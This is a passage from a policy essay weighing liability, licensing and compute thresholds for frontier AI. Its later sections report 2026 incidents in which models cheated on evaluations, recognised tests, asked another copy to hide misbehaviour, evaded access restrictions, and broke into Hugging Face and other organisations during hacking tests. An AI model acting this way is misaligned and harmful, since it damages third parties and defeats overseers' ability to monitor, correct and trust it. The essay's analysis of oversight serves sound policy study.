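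Castro's last objection is that American rules wouldn't stop foreign developers, who can publish models for anyone to download. He compares this to encryption, where restrictions on American providers would do little to keep the technology from determined criminals. The objection is convincing for abilities that foreign models already have. But if an American model is six months ahead of any downloadable model, holding it back keeps its abilities from attackers for up to six months. Castro thinks the real problem is that so much important software is insecure, and he would rather repair it than suppress AI. But repairs take time, and delaying a model's release could provide some of it.

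Instead of prior approval, Castro wants more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models in partnership with their developers. He says the major developers have generally not objected to giving the government access. But a voluntary arrangement is weakest when a company expects bad results, because that company has the most to gain by staying out.

### Regulating companies

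A different criticism of the existing laws is that they regulate models at all. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead, for example any developer whose annual spending on AI research or compute exceeds a set amount. They argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to danger. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

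They also argue that many of the risks don't come from any one model. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, a spy might steal a new training method, or managers might hand over most of their research to AI. A supervisor who looks at the whole company can cover these cases, but a rule about a model's properties doesn't. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their products change quickly. The companies concerned should also be easy to identify, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States.

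They think the main task of regulation for now is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks before clearly dangerous models appear. They take no position on how strict the rules should be. Company-based regulation could require only reports, or it could require the company itself to hold a licence, like the federal charter that some Democrats favour. People on both sides of the argument about approval could therefore support it.

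The state laws already combine the two approaches, because their main duties apply only when both the model and the company are large. They measure a company's size by its revenue, which seems worse than measuring it by spending. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell would not count as large in California, however much compute it used, and so would not need a safety framework. A spending threshold would cover this laboratory, but not a small company that acquired a dangerous ability cheaply, perhaps by training on a bigger model's answers. New York's original bill did cover models trained this way if they cost more than $5 million to train, but only if their developer had spent over $100 million in total on frontier training.

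### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Disclosure rules don't require developers to install particular safeguards. If the law requires little else, a developer's main legal reason to be careful is that it may have to pay damages. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when that threat is enough. In the ideal case, a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes takes every precaution likely to save more in damages than it costs, so officials don't need to tell it which ones to take.

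Shavell named four conditions that determine how far reality departs from this ideal: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would be likely to sue, and how much each system costs to run. He thought knowledge and running costs usually favour liability, and the other two favour regulation.

Developers know more about their own models than officials do. They have the training data, test results and records of internal use, so a regulator that dictated safeguards could easily choose the wrong ones. But this advantage is smaller for catastrophes than for everyday faults, because no developer has seen an AI catastrophe. A regulator that receives incident reports from every company may notice a pattern that no single company could see. Companies also have little reason to pay for research into a danger if their competitors would benefit equally,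 which is an argument for public research or required testing.

The company's ability to pay is a much bigger problem. What a developer expects to lose from an accident is roughly:

expected payment = chance of an accident × chance that victims win × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion in damage, and a safeguard costing $300 million would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. The safeguard prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a company with only $10 billion can't lose more than that, so the safeguard reduces its expected losses by just $100 million, even if the victims are certain to win in court. If the company cared only about money, it would not buy the safeguard, and it would be no more careful if the possible damage rose to $1 trillion.

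Defenders of liability can rightly answer that the largest developers are worth a great deal and that bankruptcy is a strong deterrent. But much of an AI company's value comes from profits that investors expect in the future, and those would shrink as soon as people traced a disaster to its model. In the worst case that the MIRI team fears, nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case.

Victims of a catastrophe may not win damages even when the developer has the money to pay them. They would have to show which model the attacker used and that the developer's carelessness contributed to the harm. The developer can usually blame the attacker. New York's original bill made a developer responsible for another person's act only if the developer's own conduct was a substantial factor, the act was a foreseeable result, and better safeguards could have prevented it. The amended law still lets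 a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible.

According to Wilson Sonsini, the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations, while California's has no such clause. The California and New York laws preserve people's rights under other laws, so victims could still sue for ordinary negligence. Published frameworks might help them by showing what a company had promised. The incident reports would probably help less, because all three states exempt them from public records requests, although a court might order a company to produce its own copies.

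Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation because courts become involved only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful and careless companies alike. This advantage is small when there are only five to ten companies to supervise, and a court case over thousands of deaths would be enormously expensive. For frontier AI, these expenses matter less than the delay to useful models, which reporting duties largely avoid because developers don't have to wait for approval.

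By these conditions, liability suits ordinary harms, such as bad financial advice from a chatbot, much better than it suits catastrophes. Because regulators make mistakes too, Shavell thought the best policy would often combine liability with regulation that sets a minimum standard for everyone. Meeting the standard shouldn't automatically protect a company from lawsuits, since a company with that protection would have no legal reason to do more than the minimum.

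Compulsory insurance could cover part of the harm that a company can't afford to pay for. If the law made the developer in the example carry $50 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $1 billion without the safeguard and $500 million with it. The developer would then have a reason to buy the safeguard, which costs $300 million but would cut the premium by about $500 million. An insurer would also want to inspect the company before setting a price, much as a regulator might.

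Liability without prior approval works only if insurers can judge the risk and survive the claims. They have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and one widely used model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. Nuclear power had a similar problem. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and now makes them share larger losses among themselves, but it also caps what they owe. Taxpayers or victims may have to bear losses above that cap, which are the losses liability could not deter to begin with.

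Lawmakers could instead require specific precautions. If the law required the company to install the $300 million safeguard, its assets wouldn't matter. But the government would have to know which safeguards work, and a detailed list would soon be out of date. The EU partly avoids this problem by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks without prescribing every method. New York's original bill took a similar approach by forbidding unreasonable risk and letting a court intervene before an accident. Of the American laws and bills without prior approval, it probably came closest to covering harms too large for any company to pay for. The attorney general would still have had to learn of the danger in time, and would have depended largely on safety plans and incident reports that the developer had written.

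## Whether a number fixed today still marks the danger later

A law that sets a threshold in operations, whether as a ceiling or as a trigger for reports and audits, works only while that number of operations produces roughly the same abilities. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP blocks a dangerous ability as long as developers need more than 10^25 FLOP to produce it. If better methods cut the requirement to 10^24 FLOP, a developer can produce the ability legally, and inspectors who count operations will find no violation.

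The best-known version of this objection is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker was criticising the triggers in the US executive order and the EU's AI Act, but a ceiling has the same weakness. She noted that nobody had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and that small models kept overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

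These comparisons somewhat overstate her case, because a model a tenth of the size takes just as much compute to train if it trains on ten times as much text. But the trend also appears in direct comparisons of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although the two took about the same compute to train.

### How fast the requirement falls

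Researchers usually call this decline algorithmic progress, although it also includes better data. The standard estimate, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the 2024 paper's data covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, and the 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is equivalent to a decline of between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold a year.

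Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure from newer models. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that, among models a developer trains by the same recipe, capability rises with the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. This estimate depends heavily on k. Using k from either of the first two Llama families gives a factor of four or five, and using k from the third gives twenty. The overall range is a factor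 of 1 to 50.

The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and counts their post-training. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold in an average that gives more weight to the levels the paper treats as most informative. For the following year, the paper forecasts a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

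Anson Ho, who led the benchmark study, reviewed the field in a 2026 Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess for all training is tenfold progress a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says this could easily change. He admits that one of his papers wrongly assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. A critic thinks this could have made the paper's estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold progress a year if data and model size stay fixed.

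The rate also depends on the skill. Eli's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates it at roughly 2.5- to 3.5-fold for predicting text and answering knowledge questions, but above tenfold for mathematics and coding. If hacking improves as quickly as coding, a ceiling would weaken fastest against cyberattacks, one of the dangers governments worry about most.

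Algorithmic progress might not continue at its past rate under a ceiling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing the transformer with an older network design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues, the advantage of modern methods passes 20,000 times at 10^23. For very small runs, a decade of progress might amount to only 20-fold, or about 35% a year. The 20,000 figure is uncertain because the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. But the results suggest that much of the measured progress came from running a few good ideas on ever more chips, and a ceiling would stop that growth in computing power.

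*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which every improvement needs more compute to be useful, so capabilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing. Past rates of improvement may therefore overstate how quickly a ceiling would go out of date. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they had large runs to work with. Under a lasting limit, they might look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do, so nobody can say by how much past rates mislead.

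### Three years under a ceiling

If an ability needs 10^25 FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

compute needed = 10^25 ÷ r^t

If the compute required for the ability falls by a factor of three each year, after three years it will be 10^25 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If it falls by a factor of six each year, it will be 10^25 ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The last column below shows how long a ceiling would last if a government set it at a tenth of today's requirement as a precaution.

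| Yearly fall | Estimate from | Needed after three years | Tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.9 years |
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 15 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10^22 FLOP | 12 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 10 months |
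| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 7 months |

A treaty that took two years to come into force would lose most of that margin before it began, even at threefold a year.

Small clusters make the problem worse. The MIRI team's draft treaty does not require anyone to register a cluster of up to 16 H100 chips. On the drafters' assumptions about chip speed, such a cluster would need 20 years to perform 10^25 operations. If the computation needed for the same capability fell 3-fold a year, then after three years the job would take 3.7 × 10^23 operations, or nine months. At 6-fold a year, it would take 4.6 × 10^22 operations, or 34 days. Training without approval would still break the treaty, but no inspector would be there to notice. At 60-fold a year, the job would take 49 minutes, a result implausible enough to be a good reason not to extend that estimate over three years.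 Part of the catch-up rate also probably comes from copying stronger models, which a ceiling would stop anyone from building.

### More ability from the same training run

Even if training methods did not improve, developers could get more out of a permitted model by using more compute for each answer. The model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer can usually replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP might therefore do some of the work of one trained with 10^25. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times as much compute per answer can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

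In the first case, an answer that normally costs one cent would cost between $1 and $10. No company could serve all its customers at that price, but an attacker may need only a few answers. The price is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Better algorithms account for about a factor of three, and cheaper hardware and competition account for the rest.

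This method has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in computation, because performance levels off until researchers find better ways to use it. But the article also shows that performance on the ARC Prize puzzles had not levelled off after a 10,000-fold increase. Miotti's proposed speed limit would restrict such use only above the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, and the draft treaty has no speed limit.

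Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a distilled version of a Llama 2 model that took 50 times less compute than the original, though they recommend that regulators assume a saving of at most about tenfold. Distillation mainly spreads abilities that already exist, so a ceiling set early enough leaves no dangerous model to copy. If the ceiling comes late, anyone can use the old models as teachers. A related technique called kickstarting, however, lets the student surpass its teacher.

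Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, has probably contributed more to recent progress, but its effect is hard to isolate. Ho and colleagues find that the capability of the best models grew by 0.35 units a year on their scale before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which developers train largely through reinforcement learning. But the acceleration began months before the first reasoning model appeared. Their method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none.

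A ceiling on all training computation covers reinforcement learning, because the developer has to run chips to do it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic expected in early 2025 that they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same rate for only one or two more years before running short of computing capacity. Reinforcement learning is much less of a loophole than computation at the time of use, provided that the law doesn't count only pretraining.

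Developers can also combine models. Hooker notes that models working together often do far better than any one alone, and that the rules do not make clear which models' compute to count. Ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would all be legal under a ceiling of 10^25, although together they took 9 × 10^25. If the ceiling applied to the total, a company could exceed it by linking ten harmless products. Developers can also build a larger model out of a smaller trained one, and Pistillo and Villalobos think this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute.

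### How a limit on supercomputers failed

Compute thresholds, like some other legal rules, use a measurable proxy for something harder to measure. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how such rules fail when the proxy stops matching the rule's purpose. One of its cases, like compute thresholds, involves counting operations.

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers to keep other countries from using them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. Regulators defined a supercomputer by its speed, and in 1991 the threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and foreign companies made them too, so the rule cost American manufacturers sales while protecting less and less. The Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, 7,000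 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then raised it three times in 2000, ending at 85,000. On average, the threshold roughly doubled each year over those nine years.

In the late 1990s, engineers also learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Anyone could exceed any threshold by buying enough permitted machines, much as a developer might combine permitted models. The government kept the MTOPS rule until 2006 anyway. For nearly seven years, according to the article, the measure no longer had any significant connection to the rule's purpose.

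An AI compute ceiling could be harder to keep up to date than the MTOPS threshold. American manufacturers gained each time that threshold rose, but a compute ceiling has to fall to keep giving the same protection, and each cut forbids training runs that were previously legal. The companies that understand the technology best would therefore have a reason to oppose every revision.

The Institute for Law & AI recommends writing the rule's purpose into the law, regularly reviewing whether the proxy still serves it, and letting an agency change the number quickly. US officials did this with AI chips. After they restricted exports to China in October 2022, Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just outside the rule. A year later the Commerce Department announced a new rule that covered the redesigned chips and took effect in less than a week. But a ceiling eroding sixfold a year would have lost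 more than half of a tenfold margin in the year before that announcement.

### What it costs to keep a ceiling effective

The simplest fix is to lower the ceiling on a schedule, for example to a third of its level each year, but estimates differ on how fast the compute requirement falls. After three years, this ceiling would be eight times too high if the requirement had fallen sixfold a year. If the requirement had fallen only 1.6-fold a year, the ceiling would be more than six times too low and would forbid harmless models. The same schedule would lower the draft treaty's ceiling from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 in a little over four years, and a training run of that size costs about ten thousand dollars.

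Each cut to the ceiling would also force inspectors to look for smaller clusters, as the treaty's drafters recognise. In the MIRI paper *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse, so a government that waits has less time to act.

The threshold could also count more stages of training, as the EU's already does. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only once it passes 15% of the original training compute. They chose this level because smaller amounts rarely create new general abilities, and because Hugging Face hosts more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone, too many for any regulator to follow. They would also adjust for the computation that distillation saves. With a tenfold adjustment, a model distilled with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 2 × 10^25. The regulator would then have to find out which models' answers a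 developer had trained on, which is difficult now that so much text online comes from AI. Computation during use is even harder to include, because it depends on what the user does later.

Heim and Koessler see more promise in "effective compute", which multiplies the number of operations by the efficiency of the methods. If a developer's methods are ten times as efficient as a fixed baseline, a run of 10^24 FLOP counts as 10^25. In principle, a ceiling in these units wouldn't become outdated as methods improve. But somebody has to measure the multiplier, and a small experiment may give the wrong value for a large run. In the comparison with the LSTM, the transformer's advantage grew fourfold when the run became 30 times larger. The developer would also have to reveal its methods, and the regulator would have to judge how good the resulting models were, which brings back many of the difficulties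 of a capability ceiling.

Governments could instead restrict research, as the draft treaty does. Barnett thinks they would have to if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Scher describes problems with enforcement, and Barnett adds that researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate and that governments may not let inspectors into secret military programmes.

It is unclear which research a government would have to stop. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the move to the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, and that most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. If progress depends on a few big ideas like these, a ban might achieve a lot by preventing just one, but officials would have to recognise it beforehand. Epoch AI gives better data at least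 as much credit as such ideas. If that is right, a ban on algorithm research would miss much of the progress unless it also controlled how companies write, filter and buy their training text.

### Whether the trigger lasts longer

A fixed trigger for licence reviews also becomes a less reliable sign of danger over time, and a growing number of models cross it. About 20 models had crossed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 above that level by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10^26. Regulators would spend more and more of their time on ordinary models, while some dangerous ones could stay below the trigger.

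Even so, a compute threshold that triggers testing can stay useful for longer than a ceiling can. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models with the most compute. Regulators can test those models, restrict only the ones that prove dangerous, and raise the threshold if a whole generation turns out to be safe. For finding new dangers, it doesn't matter much if an old ability comes to need less compute, as long as somebody has already tested for it.

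Falling compute requirements matter a great deal once a regulator has refused a licence. If the refused model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the compute needed for the same ability falls sixfold a year, another developer could match it with less than 10^25 about 15 months later, without applying for a licence. To catch that developer, the regulator would have to lower the trigger, although having too many models above it is a reason to raise it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow only increases. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold to take account of better algorithms.

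Hooker would replace the fixed number with a moving one. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5% to 10%. This would keep the workload predictable and catch efficient models that a measure of compute alone would miss. But it wouldn't catch the second developer in the example if the refused ability had become so common by then that the developer's model ranked below the top tenth. The index also wouldn't work as a ceiling, because it would forbid the top tenth of models every year even if they were harmless.

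An early draft of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed, tried to solve this by tying the rule to a fixed level of performance. It covered any model trained with enough compute that it would likely match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That standard would stay the same as algorithms improved. But as it became cheaper to reach, smaller and smaller companies would have to predict their models' benchmark scores before training.

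## Whether a later review can find the danger in time

Even if the trigger picks out the right model, a licence review protects people only if its tests reveal what the model can and will do, and if it takes place before the harm. Events in 2026 raised serious doubts about both conditions.

### When a model outgrows the test

METR publishes a widely used measure of how much an AI can do by itself, the 50% time horizon. It is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. It doesn't measure how long the model can run.

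In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test or uses forbidden strategies instead of doing the task. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
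|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given, as the tasks can't measure this range reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. If a law allowed time horizons of up to 24 hours, the model would pass under METR's usual method and fail under either of the others. It isn't obvious which method a regulator should prefer, because a model that exploits a fault in a programming test shows some of the skill that makes people worry about cyberattacks, even if it hasn't shown that it can program.

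METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable, but relying on the trend works worst for a model that departs from it, which is the kind a review most needs to catch. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's report. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A licensing agency could avoid this dependence on the company, because it could demand the data by law and publish without the company's consent.

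### What a model does outside the test

A regulator also needs to know how a model will behave, which is harder to establish if the model can detect that it is being tested. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

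METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misbehaviour was so easy to see, because it suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since the model might only have learned to avoid detection. Good test results therefore become weaker evidence of safety as models improve, though bad ones are still strong evidence against a model. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't determine whether a model is hiding misbehaviour, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

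OpenAI accepts that it is a problem when models recognise tests. In September guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it advises developers to track whether this happens and to set levels at which it blocks further progress.

Behaviour also depends on the software around the model. After an incident in July, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into the computers it is running on. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. If the model did this once in 100 attempts without them, a reviewer who tested only the finished product might see it once in 10,000. Both rates would be correct, but the lower one would be little help in judging the risk inside the company or after a theft, when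 the model may run without those controls.

Some failures take time to appear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model OpenAI trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it did things that the company's existing tests had not revealed. In one exercise, OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but it got past the restrictions on outside access and posted them on a public website. Earlier models had given up, but this one took about an hour to get the results out, so a half-hour test would have missed the problem.

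OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that checks a model's whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. That conclusion counts against a licence that depends on one examination and supports one that begins with limited use and expands as evidence accumulates.

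### Dangers that tests did find

Evaluators have still found serious hazards. The UK government's AI Security Institute found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to carry out attacks, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

OpenAI's own testing also changed how it handled Astra. Before the model's release, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the lower "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development, whatever the company plans to do with it. OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra and kept many training and testing jobs paused until it could move them to more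 secure systems.

This is roughly how a licence review should work, although the company was judging itself. But the testers knew which ability they were looking for. Pachocki has admitted that OpenAI may not be testing for the next abilities to appear, which is a reason to expect less success with unfamiliar dangers.

### Accidents before any release

Several of the year's incidents happened during training or testing. In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it never intended to release. One of them later carried out most of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Many copies of the model were taking a difficult hacking test as separate agents. They were supposed to have no contact with each other and no access to the internet, but they gained both, and in July they broke into Hugging Face while looking for help with the test.

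Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that a METR investigation found about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says most of the agents already had the answer they needed and kept going because they had misunderstood how the test would score them, so the attack didn't improve their results. Some agents refused to take part, which shows that copies of one model can behave differently in the same situation.

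There were warning signs before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The first message appeared on 12 May, during a training run, and an internal team noticed some of the activity later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation.

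A review before release couldn't have prevented this, because nobody would have applied to release the main model involved. A review of the testing arrangements might have prevented it. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs but not these evaluations, and it estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the June alert shows that a warning is only useful if the people who receive it understand it and stop the work.

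After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in six of those runs, a Claude model broke into the systems of a real organisation, with three organisations affected in total. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, meant the tests were set up with a live connection.

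The three models involved reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real in all four of its runs and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped its attack. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so that it was available. It had noted in its written reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. A model can therefore be dangerous because it mistakes reality for a test. Anthropic thinks the newest model's behaviour may be a sign of improvement, but warns against concluding much from three cases.

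A short review could easily miss such behaviour. Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk, a reviewer who watched 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in, and would need to watch around 70,000 for a 95% chance. In fact, the risk varied between exercises, with four of the six break-ins coming from the same one, so choosing the right test matters at least as much as running many.

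Meta disclosed a similar breach in August, which Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes to a configuration error. According to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Muse Spark 1.1 changed the victim's internal systems during a test that Irregular had worked on. Google later confirmed that a Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, again in a test run by Irregular, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) notes. If a licensing system relied on a few approved testing companies, one careless company could cause accidents at several developers.

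On 20 September another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, this time during training. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

| Developer | Date in 2026 | Stage | What happened | Could a review before release have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | internal hacking test | agents broke into Hugging Face | no, OpenAI never planned to release the main model |
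| Anthropic | from April | hacking tests with Irregular | models broke into three organisations | only if it also covered the test set-up |
| Meta | disclosed in August | hacking test with Irregular | a model broke into one company | only if it also covered the test set-up |
| Google | May | hacking test by Irregular | a model broke into three companies | only if it also covered the test set-up |
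| OpenAI | 20 September | training | a model gained limited internet access | no, it happened during training |

A release review might even have made such accidents more likely, because a regulator would want developers to run these hacking tests. Anthropic now argues that test environments need the same security as any other system that runs its models. A low enough ceiling would have prevented all five incidents, since the models wouldn't have existed. But the damage was limited, and a regulator could have required better isolation and monitoring without banning the models. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence against reviewing models only at release than against reviewing them at all.

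### Why nobody can take back published weights

As long as a model stays on its developer's servers, a regulator can correct a mistake, because the developer can add a filter, block a customer or switch the model off. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model responsible.

A model's weights are a very large file of numbers. Anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the model without contacting the developer. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and downloads in less than 20 minutes at one gigabit per second. A court can order a website to delete the file, but people who have already downloaded it will still have identical copies.

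Once a developer publishes a model, it also loses its other safeguards. Its monitors run on its own servers, so it can't see what people do with their copies, and users can often undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests. If someone finds a way to get more out of the model two years later, the method works on every copy. A regulator deciding whether to allow publication therefore has to consider what people might eventually do with the model as well as what it does in today's tests.

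OpenAI had a minor case of this when its long-running model posted results it should have kept private. The company quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method, and several later record-holders in the same public competition used it. The information was harmless in that case.

Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them, except that no authority has approved it. A thief can take the weights as soon as training produces them, so if the model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, a review at release may come months after the risk began.

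### Moving the review earlier

Supporters of licensing would answer most of this by holding the review earlier. Anderljung and colleagues already wanted governments to intervene during development, and ControlAI would require a licence for training. Companies' existing procedures often don't apply that early. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with California's law and the EU's AI Act in mind, and it covers the company's released models but only some risks from internal use.

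OpenAI has since extended its reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust the model's behaviour. It says frontier models should train without live internet access.

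On 29 September the company proposed more specifically that a developer should have to prepare a safety case before beginning reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Several senior managers, such as the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the managers in charge of the run, such as the research vice-president, would also answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, which might have helped in June.

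The Indian Express reports that OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The guidelines also don't cover internal or external deployment. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that full implementation would be a huge improvement on current practice, but isn't sure it would be enough.

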